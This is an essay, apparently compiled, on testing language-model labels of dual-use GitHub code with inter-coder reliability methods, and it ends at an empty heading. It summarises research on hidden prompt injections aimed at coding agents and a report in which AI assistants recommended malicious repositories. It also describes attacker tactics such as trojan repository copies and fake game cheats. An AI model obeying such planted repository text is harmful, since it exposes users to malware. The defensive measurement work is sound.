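# Checking a language model's labels of dual-use code with inter-coder reliability

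## Repository labels and how content analysis tests them

Content analysis is the social-science method of sorting texts into categories by written rules. Communication researchers use it on news reports, speeches and posts, and over several decades they have developed checks on the people who do the sorting, called coders. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many researchers have used large language models as coders. Some of them study computer security and use texts from GitHub, the most widely used platform for publishing open-source software. The model labels each project as malicious or not, based on what its owner has written about it.

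A project on GitHub is called a repository. Besides code, a repository has metadata: a title, a short description, usually a README (the page of text that a visitor sees first), a count of the stars other users have given it, and a link to its owner's profile. *MalTotal* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a count of more than 518 million repositories on GitHub. Metadata are far shorter than code, so a model needs less compute to read them.

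Malicious intent is hard to infer from a repository because much security software is dual-use code, which serves both attack and defence or teaching. A port scanner shows administrators and intruders alike which services a network exposes. A keylogger records what someone types, and one that a student writes for a course may differ from one that a thief installs only in whose computer it runs on.

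### The labelling of 22,200 educational repositories

In *Unveiling A Hidden Risk*, Masud and Faloutsos (2024) searched GitHub for repositories whose description or README contained a phrase such as "for educational purpose only", excluding forks (copies of other people's repositories). The search returned 35,200 repositories published between 2008 and June 2023. They gave the model only the roughly 22,200 that had both a description and a README.

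The model was gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, a mid-2023 version of GPT-3.5. The prompt told it to act as a security professional, gave it the title, description and README of one repository, and asked for one of three labels (benign, malicious or gray-area) with no explanation. The prompt did not define the labels. Because a generative model can give different answers to the same question, Masud and Faloutsos queried it twice about every repository and kept the 9,294 that it labeled malicious both times. They used further queries to sort these by type of malware, and keyloggers were the largest group at 1,071. Finally, they reviewed the contents of a random 100 of these repositories by hand and estimated the model's precision, the share of flagged items that are truly malicious, at 85%.

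The model labeled 9,294 repositories malicious on both tries. The paper gives this as about 26% of the collection, but that percentage is based on all 35,200 repositories, including some 13,000 that the model never read. The share is 42% of the repositories it did read.

GPT-3.5 and its error rate are out of date, but newer studies still use the same design. Tania, Masud and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Creating Malware Repositories on GitHub and Why?*, applied it to people rather than repositories. GPT-4 read the profiles of 14,267 malware repository authors and labelled 3,339 of them malicious. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a model read READMEs on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reported whether the code in them opened unknown network connections or accessed local files.

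The most recent case, Nakibly and Babo's *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), used current models to search GitHub for text that human readers cannot see but AI agents can. One OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, screened bug reports, proposed code changes and comments, and a stronger one, gpt-5.6-terra, re-examined what it flagged. A filter for template text left 1,019 items that the stronger model had labeled "attack". Nakibly and Babo reviewed them all by hand and agreed with the label on 32. They also found 11 attacks to which the model had given a milder label. A third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened READMEs, and 94% of the 1,864 repositories it flagged contained nothing aimed at agents.

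The screening prompt told the model to flag an item when unsure, and neither OpenAI model was given the item's visible body or the rest of the repository, so Nakibly and Babo had planned for false alarms and the work of clearing them. But a team that relied on the model's labels alone would have reported 1,019 attacks when there were 43.

### Uses of the labels, and who bears the errors

The simplest use of repository labels is to count them. In the introduction to *MalTotal*, Zhao and colleagues cite the Riverside result as 9,294 of 35,200 educational repositories "containing malicious content". They do not mention there that a model assigned the labels from metadata, or that a hand check had found about one in seven of the sampled labels wrong. A count can be about right even when many labels are wrong, because benign repositories that the model flags partly cancel out malicious ones that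 it misses. If one kind of error is more common, though, the count will be too high or too low, and anyone who reuses it will repeat the error.

When labels decide which repositories to remove, errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. Zhao and colleagues built a system in which the model reads excerpts of the code instead of metadata, and ran it on 120,000 repositories. It flagged 1,553. Two security researchers reviewed these independently, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. They rejected 502 as false positives, mainly borderline or harmless tools, such as legitimate remote administration programs, that behave much like malware. They excluded another 487 because the README stated that the repository was for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), security research or malware collection. The remaining 564 went to GitHub's security team.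 If all 1,553 had been reported, nearly two in three reports would have named a repository that the reviewers did not confirm as malicious.

A wrongful removal deprives the owner of a public place to share the work, and it can also harm defenders. In March 2021 GitHub took down a demonstration exploit for ProxyLogon, a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. The security firm Tenable argues in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal stopped researchers from analysing the exploit and working out how to detect it, while attackers kept using the flaw on a large scale.

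Missing a malicious repository hurts the people who download from it. In *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* (2026), a developer described finding a copy of one of their own projects through a search engine. The copy had the same name, description and history, but somebody had added a README link to a zip archive containing a trojan. A script that looked for the same pattern found about 10,000 such repositories. GitHub had taken roughly six weeks to remove the first two.

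A third, less visible use is in screening the text and code that companies train language models on. For code, these companies have no common rules. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes developers who either trust whatever the supplier of a dataset did or set up costly checks of their own, which are often inconsistent with each other. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) shows how such a filter can work on biology texts. A keyword list picks out suspect documents, and a small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model makes the decision. When an example is mislabelled, the classifier learns the error and repeats it across the whole collection. A code filter that treated every keylogger as malware would remove teaching material, and the trained model would then give less help to people who ask it about defence.

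Models seem to flag safe code wrongly more often than they miss malicious code. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) found that they caught most malicious packages but frequently flagged safe ones. The MalTotal review and Nakibly and Babo's review also suggest this, but researchers who review only what a model has flagged will find few of the cases it missed.

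### From codebook to full coding

Before sorting 22,200 repositories, a content analyst would write a codebook, which contains the definitions and rules that coders use to assign labels. The analyst would have to decide, for instance, whether a working keylogger with an educational disclaimer counts as malicious. Two people then label the same sample of repositories without seeing each other's labels, which is called double-coding. The analyst measures their agreement with a coefficient such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If agreement is too low, the analyst usually suspects the codebook, rewrites it, and tests it again on new repositories. The remaining disagreements are settled in a step called adjudication before anyone codes the full set.

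In *Generative Large Language Models (gLLMs) in Content Analysis*, Kravets-Meinke, Schmid-Petri and colleagues (2025) have a language model take over the last and longest step of this process. Before that, the model and at least two trained people code a pilot sample of perhaps 50 texts, and the researchers revise the codebook and prompt together until the results are good enough. People then code a larger random sample, which ranges from 100 to 1,250 texts in the recommendations the researchers collect. These hand-labelled, adjudicated texts are the reference set against which the researchers score the model. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues add that a category can be used to score the model only if the human coders agreed on it sufficiently among themselves. If two people using the same codebook cannot agree which repositories are malicious, a model's score against either person's labels means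 little.

Masud and Faloutsos started at the final step and then went back for a small piece of the checking.

### Stability, reproducibility, accuracy and validity

Content analysts call labels reliable when they do not depend on who assigned them or when. Krippendorff divides reliability into three types in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of a text-coding program. Stability means that a coder who relabels the same texts gives the same labels. Reproducibility, which the guide calls replicability, means that different coders working independently from the same instructions give the same labels. Accuracy means that the labels match a trusted standard.

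The tests run from weakest to strongest, because each can detect faults that the previous one misses. Having a coder repeat the work reveals carelessness or inconsistency. Adding a second coder also reveals ambiguous instructions. Comparing the labels with a trusted standard reveals all of these faults, as well as any consistent bias towards one category. Krippendorff still recommends reproducibility as the everyday measure, because trusted standards rarely exist, and if one did, nobody would need to code more than a small subsample for testing.

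That exception describes the situation with a language model fairly well. People label a few hundred repositories, the model labels the other 22,000, and the human labels become the standard for testing accuracy, which content analysts could seldom test. This test depends on whether the human labels can be trusted, and the way to find out is to test their reproducibility. The work therefore still begins with two human coders, even if they label only one repository in a hundred.

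Labels also need to be valid, meaning that they capture the property they are named for. Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) point out in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning* that researchers cannot measure validity directly. They infer it from labels that coders reproduce consistently, but this inference fails when coders share a mistake. A vague codebook or a shared habit of reading can lead every coder to the same wrong label, and the agreement coefficient will then be high.

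The copied repositories with the trojan show that labels can be a reliable record of how a repository is described without being a valid record of what it does. Two careful people who read a genuine project's title and description, attached to a poisoned copy, could easily agree on "benign", and they would choose the same label a month later. Their labels would also match a standard drawn up from the same metadata. The labels would therefore pass the tests of stability, reproducibility and accuracy even though the archive infects computers.

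In the Riverside study, the property being measured changes between the prompt and the reported result. The prompt asked the model to judge a repository's "potential maliciousness" from its metadata. Masud and Faloutsos report repositories that are malicious, though they leave checking the source code to future work, and Zhao and colleagues cite the number as referring to malicious content. The two teams also treated disclaimers differently. Zhao and colleagues excluded repositories whose READMEs declared security research, while Masud and Faloutsos collected repositories because they carried a disclaimer, then counted as malicious the two in five that the model labeled that way. A keylogger whose README declares security research might well be included in Masud and Faloutsos's total but not in Zhao and colleagues', even if neither team made a coding error.

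The Riverside checks gave one model the same prompt twice for each repository, which tests the stability of its labels. The two answers were identical in almost all cases, but that kind of agreement is easy to get. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues cite an experiment that found near-perfect consistency between runs when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, was set to zero, although GPT-4 still fell short of acceptable consistency. A model that always treats the word "ransomware" as proof of malice will make the same mistake both times, and the rule of keeping only unanimous labels will not catch it. Tania and colleagues used five queries per author at five temperatures and took a majority vote, but all five answers came from GPT-4 and so from a single coder.

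Nothing in the Riverside study tests reproducibility. No second coder, human or machine, labelled the repositories from the same instructions.

The hand check covers only repositories that the model had called malicious twice, so it can give a rough figure for precision but none for recall, the share of truly malicious items that the model flags. It would miss any malicious repositories among the roughly 12,900 that did not get the label twice. The paper also does not give the checkers' decision rules or say whether two people judged each repository separately, so the reliability of the human judgments is untested. Tania and colleagues used a better check, in which three experts followed written guidelines and independently judged 200 authors drawn from all three of the model's categories. The model's label matched the experts' majority vote for 172 of them.

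### Where a model departs from a human coder

A few weeks of ordinary content-analysis work could close most of these gaps. But two features of language models create problems that content analysts did not face in the same form.

One problem is correlated errors, which are mistakes that two coders make on the same items more often than their separate error rates predict. Oschatz and colleagues stress that human coders make them too, and in their simulation, biases that differ from coder to coder can cancel out while shared ones remain. Models may share many more biases than human coders do, because two runs of one model share all their training and different companies' models have learned from much of the same text. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five models as "independent classifiers" to separate requests for malicious code from questions about security,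 and measured their performance only by how well they agreed with one another, with no human baseline. If the five models tend to mislabel the same requests, their agreement makes the labels look more accurate than they are.

A prompt is also easier to change than a codebook. Retraining human coders on a new codebook takes time, and the coders know it happened. A researcher can reword a prompt and have a complete new set of labels within a day, with no record of the old set unless someone keeps it. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues report that replacing "classify" with "classification" is enough to alter a model's performance. They also warn that companies update their models without telling users, so what looks like the same model can give different results a few weeks later. A label is therefore specific to a configuration, meaning the model version, the prompt, the settings and the rule for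 reading the answer. The 9,294 malicious repositories came from one version of GPT-3.5. The prompt told it that it was a security professional, offered three labels without defining them, and ruled out explanations. A repository counted only if the model gave it the same label twice. Masud and Faloutsos report no second wording, so we don't know how much a different prompt would have changed the count.

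## Writing a codebook for malice in repository metadata

Masud and Faloutsos asked GPT-3.5 whether a repository was malicious but did not define the word. A codebook has to define it first, because "malicious" can refer to what the code can do, what its author intends, whose computers it targets, or whether it attacks the person who downloads it.

### Four questions about three repositories

The first of three invented repositories holds a keylogger that a student wrote for an operating systems course. It saves keystrokes to a file on the same machine, and the student explains in the README how to run it safely in a virtual machine. The second holds a penetration-testing tool that tries leaked passwords on a company's login page. Its author, a security consultant, writes that users need a signed contract with the company. The third offers a cheat that plays a popular game automatically. Its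 README links to a zip archive, and the program inside steals the player's saved passwords.

Attackers do use the third disguise. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, reported on pages whose supposed game scripts were password-stealing malware.

| Question | Course keylogger | Penetration-testing tool | Fake game cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
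| Can the code do harm? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the author intend harm? | No | No | Yes |
| Whose computers does it target? | The student's own | Those of a client who has agreed | Those of players who have not agreed |
| Does it attack the person who downloads it? | No | No | Yes |

A coder who judges by capability labels all three malicious. One who judges by intent, or by danger to the downloader, labels only the cheat malicious. A coder who judges by target must also decide whether consent makes code aimed at other people's computers acceptable. If it does, only the cheat is malicious. Otherwise, the testing tool is malicious too, but the keylogger is not.

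Intent and danger to the downloader give the same labels here, but they can differ. Somebody who publishes working ransomware for criminals intends harm, even though the criminals can download it safely. A repository can also endanger downloaders when its owner means no harm. Sophos' *The strange tale of ischhfd83* describes 141 linked repositories, 133 of which contained a backdoor, here meaning hidden code that infected anyone who built or ran the project. A few owners appeared to be honest developers who had copied the infected code into their own work without noticing.

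Of the 133, 58% posed as game cheats and 24% as malware, exploits or attack tools. One of these, Sakura RAT, supposedly gave its user remote control of other people's computers. Many of its forms were empty, so it would not have worked, but compiling it silently downloaded malware onto the would-be attacker's machine. A coder who read only the description would probably label Sakura RAT malicious, correctly, but misidentify the victim.

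Tania and colleagues use two of these definitions in one paper. They count a repository as malware if its code "can participate in compromising devices", which is a test of capability. They then sort the owners by intent and classify more than half of the people with a malware repository as benign. Both definitions are valid, but a reader who sees only the word "malicious" cannot tell which definition a count uses.

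### GitHub's rule on dual-use content

GitHub needs a working definition of malice because it decides which repositories to take down. It published *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) about three months after removing the ProxyLogon exploit, following a month of public discussion about how to allow dual-use research.

GitHub currently bans the use of its platform "in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harms". Its examples include delivering malicious executables and managing the servers that control infected computers. It defines technical harms as overconsumption of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, where the content had "no implicit or explicit dual-use purpose" before the abuse. GitHub lets people post material for research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits, and assumes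 they mean well.

The student's keylogger and the consultant's tool could therefore stay, but the fake cheat would have to be removed. GitHub's general policies also forbid users from fraudulently misrepresenting a site's purpose, which is another reason to remove the cheat.

The rule also separates the definition from the penalty. GitHub generally allows dual-use content, but if attackers abuse a piece of it very widely, GitHub may put it behind a login or, as a last resort, remove it. Coders need the same separation, because someone who expects a label to get a student's project deleted may hesitate to apply it, and the label will then partly reflect that hesitation.

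GitHub's rule is useful as a research definition because somebody else wrote it and readers can look it up. But coders who see only metadata would struggle to apply it, because they usually can't know whether an unlawful attack is under way or what damage it has done. GitHub also does not define an "implicit" purpose, and almost any keylogger could have one. Whether code is acceptable may even depend on where it is published. GitHub regards npm, its registry of installable JavaScript packages, as a place for running code and "not for research", so the same exploit might be acceptable in a repository but unacceptable as a package.

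Disclaimers are even harder to interpret, because an honest researcher may write the same sentence as an attacker who wants to avoid removal. GitHub itself recommends that owners identify potentially harmful content in the README or code comments. Zhao and colleagues required "clear, undeniable malicious intent" and exempted repositories whose READMEs declared a research or testing purpose. This protects honest owners, but an attacker could get the same exemption by adding one line to a README.

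### A draft codebook

A codebook for metadata can use GitHub's distinction between what code can do and how people use it, as long as coders can apply every rule to the text they are given. In the draft below, coders read one repository's title, description and README. They do not see its stars or its owner's profile, because attackers can fake both and honest owners often have few stars and a sparse profile.

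Coders first identify the use that the repository's owner describes. An "attack function" is one that someone could use without permission to break into, spy on, damage or block a computer.

| Label | Use it when | Do not use it when | Borderline example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The owner offers the software for use against people who have not agreed to it | The only evidence is an attack function or a word such as "ransomware" | A keylogger "to read your partner's messages", with a disclaimer: malicious |
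| Benign | The owner describes software with no attack function, or gives a specific setting in which everyone affected has agreed | An attack function comes with only a stock phrase such as "for educational purposes only" | A port scanner with no stated purpose: benign, because listing services does not break into them |
| Gray area | The text describes the function and the setting, and they point in different directions | The text is simply short | A course keylogger with instructions for hiding it from the computer's owner: gray area |
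| Cannot tell from metadata | The text leaves out the function, or describes an attack function without a specific setting or target | The coder has the facts but finds them hard to weigh | "Python keylogger. For educational purposes only.": cannot tell |

The examples resolve much of the disagreement that the definitions leave open. Two coders who accept the definition of "malicious" can still disagree about the partner's messages because one of them gives weight to the disclaimer. The example settles that case and any others like it. Nawathe, Kadthala and Chowdhury (2024) rewrote their definitions after each round of disagreements, and their kappa nearly doubled (*Are LLMs Reliable for Qualitative Coding in Security?*).

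"Gray area" and "cannot tell" should be separate labels because they call for different remedies, even though both look like ways of avoiding a decision. A gray-area repository needs a second opinion or a better rule, since more text might not help. If a repository has only a one-line README, somebody needs to open the code. When a prompt offers only "benign", "malicious" and "gray-area", as the one Masud and Faloutsos used did, the model has to give that repository one of those three labels, and nobody can later separate the ambiguous repositories from those with too little information.

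A separate "cannot tell" label also shows how uncertain the total is. Suppose coders label 30 of 100 repositories malicious and 20 "cannot tell". If the other labels are right, between 30% and 50% of the repositories have a malicious use. If the coders had to put those 20 in other categories, they would produce a single figure that looks more precise but depends on their guesses. The "cannot tell" group could be large in a collection assembled by searching for educational disclaimers.

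Coders should answer a separate question about whether a repository endangers people who download it, with only two possible answers, "warning signs" and "cannot tell". There is no "safe" label, because an attacker controls the text and can leave out anything suspicious. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026), a security company's report on about 7,600 malicious repositories, describes one whose README told Windows users to click "Run anyway" if a security prompt appeared. Coders could count that as a warning sign, along with a README that offers an unexplained zip archive in place of the usual installation steps. An ordinary download link should not count, since many legitimate projects have one. Even the "Run anyway" rule will flag some legitimate projects by small developers who have not paid for the certificate that stops Windows from warning their users.

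### Copied and AI-written descriptions

On the first question, all three invented repositories get the label "benign". The student and the consultant each described a specific setting in which everyone had agreed, and the owner of the cheat described no attack function. The cheat's label fits the text but not the software. More training would not fix this, because the coders applied the rules correctly.

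Many real attackers copy an existing repository, so they don't need to invent a description. *I discovered a large-scale malware distribution campaign on GitHub* describes a script that found roughly 10,000 trojan repositories among about 40,000 frequently updated ones. The script ignored what the projects were supposed to do and looked for the copied history, the zip link, and a recent change to the README that the attackers kept re-posting. The copies also listed the original developers as contributors, so a visitor who clicked through would find real people with established accounts.

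Following the link might not have exposed the attack either. The developer submitted an archive's web address to VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with many antivirus scanners, and it found nothing. VirusTotal detected the trojan only when the developer submitted the file itself.

Island investigated operators who used the same kind of malware, so the two collections may overlap. These operators copied repository owners as well as projects. One account's name differed by a single character from an established developer's, and its profile closely imitated that developer's. Another repository's README advertised a connector with 263 tools between AI agents and the data platform Databricks. The download button led to a zip archive that contained a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts and a disguised malicious script, but no connector.

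Island also asked AI assistants to find the kind of software these repositories advertised. It gave Gemini and ChatGPT the same request for a free connector to Walmart, and both found the same malicious repository. Gemini listed it first, and ChatGPT recommended it as the best place to start. If they had been two coders labelling that repository, they would have agreed perfectly and both been wrong.

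When Island asked Claude Code for a different tool, it recommended a genuine repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the installation instructions from the malicious repository's README. In other runs, it inspected that repository's contents more closely, identified them as suspicious and refused to recommend it. Island does not report the number of runs, so we can't calculate an error rate, but these examples suggest that the model's answer depended partly on how much it inspected beyond the README.

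Attackers can now have a model write the README too. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Car Diagnostic Tools on GitHub Target Repair Shops with Malware*, reported on 16 repositories that combined AI-written READMEs with real automotive code. According to Jornal 24 Horas' *Criminosos usam falsas ferramentas automotivas no GitHub para aplicar golpes* (2026), the attackers filled the READMEs with terms that mechanics search for. Victims were infected when they followed the instructions to compile the software or run installation commands. A coder who compared the README with the files might have found genuine diagnostic code and felt reassured.

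*The rise of malicious repositories on GitHub* (2026) opens with a case in which someone had apparently used a language model to rewrite a real project's description, which lost much of its technical detail. The README no longer explained how to build the program, and the only downloads were malicious Windows files. A coder could have spotted the gaps by comparing the repository with the original project, but coders normally see one repository at a time, and many honest READMEs are vague. The codebook should therefore tell coders to give no credit for polished writing and to penalize thin writing only when the missing facts make the stated use impossible to judge.

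Reading the code would catch many of these attacks, but not all. Arctic Wolf's *Malicious GitHub Campaign* describes 292 repositories that impersonated software and security brands. Each had a README with copied marketing text and a concealed link, which led through other websites to a fake download page. The malware was never in the repository, so a coder who read every file would have found only the link.

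Models that do read code also vary widely in accuracy. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.40 for the weakest model to 0.99 for the strongest. Models also had to point to the lines that made a package malicious, using a list of 47 known indicators. A person can check such an answer against the code, but a model that sees only metadata can at most point to a sentence the owner chose to write.

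A team that uses the draft codebook should therefore report how many owners describe a malicious use, and should not present that count as the number of malicious repositories. To estimate how many repositories are malicious, the team would have to inspect the code and downloads of a random sample, including repositories that the coders labelled benign.

### GPT-4's labels for 14,267 authors

Owners also write their own profiles, so labelling people from profile text raises the same problem. Tania and colleagues searched GitHub in late 2022 with 137 malware-related keywords and collected about 120,000 candidate repositories. SourceFinder, an earlier tool, narrowed these to 16,726 malware repositories with 14,267 authors. The researchers gave GPT-4 fields such as each author's name, email address, location, bio and company, along with the numbers of followers, public repositories and malware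 repositories. The published prompt includes no text or code from the repositories.

This prompt briefly defined its labels, unlike the one for the educational repositories. "Malicious" meant clear harmful intent or unauthorised activities, "Likely Malicious" meant possible harmful intent without conclusive evidence, and "Benign" meant legitimate or educational. The prompt also included six labelled authors as examples. The majority vote over five temperatures, from 0 to 1, labelled 3,339 authors malicious, 3,354 likely malicious and 7,574 benign.

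Three experts checked the profiles and GitHub activity of 200 of these authors, chosen at random. Their majority vote matched the model's label for 37 of the 40 authors labeled malicious, 35 of the 45 labeled likely malicious and 100 of the 115 labeled benign, or 86% overall. The experts disagreed with 15 of the 115 benign labels, and at that rate about 990 of the 7,574 authors labeled benign belong in another category. The paper does not report which category the experts chose for those 15, so the number of malicious authors the model missed is unknown. It also does not report how often the experts agreed with each other.

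The paper then compares the three groups and finds that malicious authors often have sparse profiles. Only 28% of them gave a full name, compared with 96% of benign authors. The figures were 11% and 76% for a location, and 16% and 70% for a bio. Among malicious authors, 59% had no followers, while 87% of benign authors had at least three.

This reasoning is circular, because GPT-4's input included those same fields when it assigned the labels. If it treated an empty profile as suspicious, the comparison would show that malicious authors have empty profiles, whatever the authors intended. The finding that malicious authors use words such as "hack" and "ransom" in their bios has the same problem, because the bios were also in the input.

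The choice of labels may have encouraged this shortcut. "Malicious" required clear evidence of harmful intent, yet 84% of the authors with that label had no bio, and a missing location or company is not evidence of intent. The prompt described these users to GPT-4 as known for creating malware repositories, and it offered no "cannot tell" label for blank profiles. The closest option was "Likely Malicious", but it implied suspicion and also covered authors with mixed signals in their profiles.

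There is some evidence that the labels reflect more than how complete a profile is. The experts, who also looked at GitHub activity, agreed with 37 of the 40 malicious labels. The published prompt contains no repository text, yet 16% of the authors labeled benign mentioned "educational purposes" in their repositories, compared with 1.4% of those labeled malicious. But people who complete their profiles may also write longer READMEs, with more room for a disclaimer. The experts saw the profiles too, so they could have shared the model's bias against blank ones.

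To test whether malicious authors really have sparse profiles, coders would have to judge intent from the repositories with the profiles hidden, then compare the profiles. An easier experiment would be to take authors whom GPT-4 had labelled benign, delete their bios, locations and company names, and resubmit the authors for labelling. Their intentions would not have changed, so any change of label to "malicious" would be due to the missing fields.

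## Having two people code the same sample

The draft codebook may seem clear to its author and still lead two readers to different labels. Having two people code the same sample shows whether it does.

### Recruiting and training coders

Coders need enough security knowledge to tell a port scanner from an exploit. *SourceFinder* (Rokon, Islam and colleagues, 2020) describes the tool that later supplied Tania and colleagues with malware repositories. Three computer scientists labeled the examples for it, because Rokon and colleagues considered the task too technical for workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

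Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015) recommend in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis* that at least one coder be someone who did not write the codebook. The writer knows what each rule was supposed to mean and may apply it as intended even where the wording is unclear. They also prefer three coders to two. If two coders disagree about keyloggers used to spy on a partner, the analyst can't easily tell whether one of them misread the rule. With a third coder, the analyst can see whether one person keeps differing from the others or the disagreements are spread across all three.

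The coders first practise on repositories that resemble those in the study but are not part of it. A repeat of the Riverside study, whose collection ended in June 2023, could use newer repositories with the same disclaimers. The coders label a batch, compare their answers and discuss the differences. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, describe a pilot test of agreement during this training and a separate final test afterwards. The analyst revises the codebook between the two tests.

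For the final test, the analyst stops editing the codebook and draws a fresh sample, which the coders label without discussion. Only this round is good evidence of reliability, because the analyst wrote some of the rules to settle how to label particular repositories in the pilot, and agreement on those repositories is bound to look high.

If agreement in the final round is too low, the same people can't label the sample again, because they will remember their first answers. Lacy and colleagues recommend replacing them, but it is cheaper to keep practising before the final round until agreement is steadily high. For coding that lasts months, Lacy and colleagues also recommend repeating the test of agreement between coders and checking each coder's labels against their own earlier ones.

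### What makes agreement count as evidence

Two people can agree for reasons unrelated to the codebook. Krippendorff therefore sets conditions for the data used to calculate agreement, and warns that breaking them usually makes agreement look better than it is.

The coders must work only from the same written instructions. If they decide in discussion during training that any program for stealing Discord passwords is malicious, whatever its README says, they will agree on every such program, but another team with the same codebook may not. Krippendorff allows training and shared understandings if the researchers can pass them on to others, so the analyst should add the decision to the codebook before the final round.

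Coders must also be replaceable. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, say coders should be "common enough to be found elsewhere". Two malware analysts who have shared an office for five years may agree because they have picked up each other's habits. Requiring security knowledge makes coders harder to replace, but a team can address this by stating an ordinary qualification, such as a university course in computer security, and recruiting people who don't work together. The person who wrote the model's prompt should not be a coder, since a vested interest in the result can also inflate agreement.

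Krippendorff adds that the coders should reflect the range of people who will rely on the data, and that two may not be enough. A penetration tester and a platform moderator could read the same README differently. If moderators will act on the labels, at least one coder should have moderation experience.

The third condition is that the coders work independently. If they discuss every doubtful repository, they will agree almost perfectly, but the analyst will have only one joint opinion on the hard cases. They also should not see the model's labels, because people tend to drift towards a suggested answer. The analyst has to remove indirect clues as well. Listing all the flagged repositories first would reveal the model's labels, so the order should be random, and nobody should tell the coders how many repositories the model flagged.

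Hayes and Krippendorff also require the items to be independent of each other, which is a problem on GitHub because attackers publish the same repository many times. If a sample contains 50 copies of one trojan's README, the coders make one decision and the analyst counts it as 50 agreements. Removing exact duplicates helps, but it would not match the trojan copies described earlier to their originals, because they differed by a link. A better method is to group near-identical READMEs, code one from each group and record the group's size.

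Coders should label every repository they receive, even if the label is "cannot tell". Rokon and colleagues told their judges to label a repository only if they were certain, and kept only unanimous labels. They started with 2,600 repositories and ended with 2,013. A few of the dropped repositories were duplicates, but for most, a judge must have been unsure or the judges must have disagreed. SourceFinder's reported precision of 89% and recall of 86% therefore apply to repositories that three experts found clear. Its accuracy is unknown on the other fifth, where a user would most want help.

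### Sampling when malice is rare

A random sample is simplest, but it may contain very few malicious repositories. In *SecurePoC*, El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) studied about 20,400 repositories with proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a known vulnerability can be attacked. They estimated that 2.5% were malicious, meaning that the code attacked the person who ran it. The draft codebook covers this in a separate question about danger to downloaders.

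Their tool, SecurePoC, searched each repository for possible warning signs, such as compiled programs, web addresses and encoded text. Of 367 randomly sampled repositories with such signs, 312 contained programs or web addresses, which they submitted to VirusTotal. An analyst with more than eight years' experience examined whatever VirusTotal flagged and confirmed malicious content in 33 repositories, or about one in ten. SecurePoC had found programs or web addresses in 4,839 repositories overall, so they estimated that roughly 500 repositories, or 2.5% of the collection, contained malicious content.

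El Yadmani and colleagues call this a lower bound, because the analyst did not look at items that VirusTotal had passed. They also checked 100 repositories in which the tool had found no warning signs, and none was malicious. But if 3% of such repositories were malicious, a sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in 20. There were nearly 14,000 such repositories, so at that rate about 400 more malicious ones could have gone unnoticed. One analyst made all these judgments, so we can't tell from the study whether another analyst would have confirmed the same 33.

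If 2.5% of repositories are malicious, a random sample of 400 will contain about 10 malicious ones, though it could easily contain 5 or 15 by chance. If the coders disagree on three of the 10 and agree on everything else, they agree on more than 99% of the sample but on only 70% of the malicious repositories. One more disagreement about a malicious repository would lower that 70% to 60%.

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide that follows Krippendorff's textbook, gives an equation for the number of codings a test needs. For four equally common labels, the equation gives a minimum of 139 codings to establish, at the usual 5% significance level, that agreement reaches 0.8 on Krippendorff's alpha, a coefficient similar to kappa. The number rises for rarer labels, to about 1,100 for a label that fits 2.5% of repositories.

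Stratified sampling avoids most of that work. The analyst divides the collection into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The model has already labelled everything, so its labels can define the strata. Suppose it has read 20,000 repositories, of which 500 are malicious, and has flagged 1,000. The analyst draws 200 from each stratum:

| Stratum | Repositories | Malicious | Sampled | Malicious in the sample (expected) | Repositories each sampled one represents |
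|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 80 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 19,000 | 100 | 200 | 1 | 95 |

The sample still has 400 repositories, but about 81 of them are now malicious instead of 10. At that share, the equation requires only about 160 codings. A team using the draft codebook would make a stratum for each of its four labels, because "gray area" and "cannot tell" may be rare too. Lacy and colleagues would keep drawing at random until every label occurs in the sample. The analyst uses the model's labels only to choose where to sample, so they can often be wrong without doing harm, provided the coders never see them.

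The coders spend half their time on unflagged repositories, even though few of these are malicious. Without them, the sample would have the same gap as the hand check by Masud and Faloutsos, which could not reveal what GPT-3.5 had missed. The coders would also soon notice that almost everything looked suspicious, and might start to expect it.

A sample drawn almost entirely from one category is also a poor test of the coders. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), five models separated requests for malicious code from questions about security, and in four of the source collections more than 99% of the prompts fell into the first category. The models' average agreement on a prompt ranged from 85% to 99% across these collections, yet Fleiss' kappa, a coefficient for more than two coders, was close to zero or slightly negative. With so few security questions, the data could hardly show whether the models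 could tell the two categories apart.

Stratified sampling makes the sample unrepresentative of the collection. About 20% of the repositories in the table's sample are malicious, compared with 2.5% of the collection. The analyst must therefore record how many repositories each sampled one represents, and use these weights in any later estimate for the whole collection. Otherwise, a reader could mistake the 20% for the collection's rate.

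A repository's weight stays the same if the model's label changes. Suppose the team rewrites the prompt and the model now flags a repository from the unflagged stratum. That repository still represents 95 repositories, because the analyst drew it at a rate of one in 95. If the team recalculates the weights from the new labels, its estimates will be wrong, and if it has kept only the new labels, it can't correct them.

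### What the coders should read

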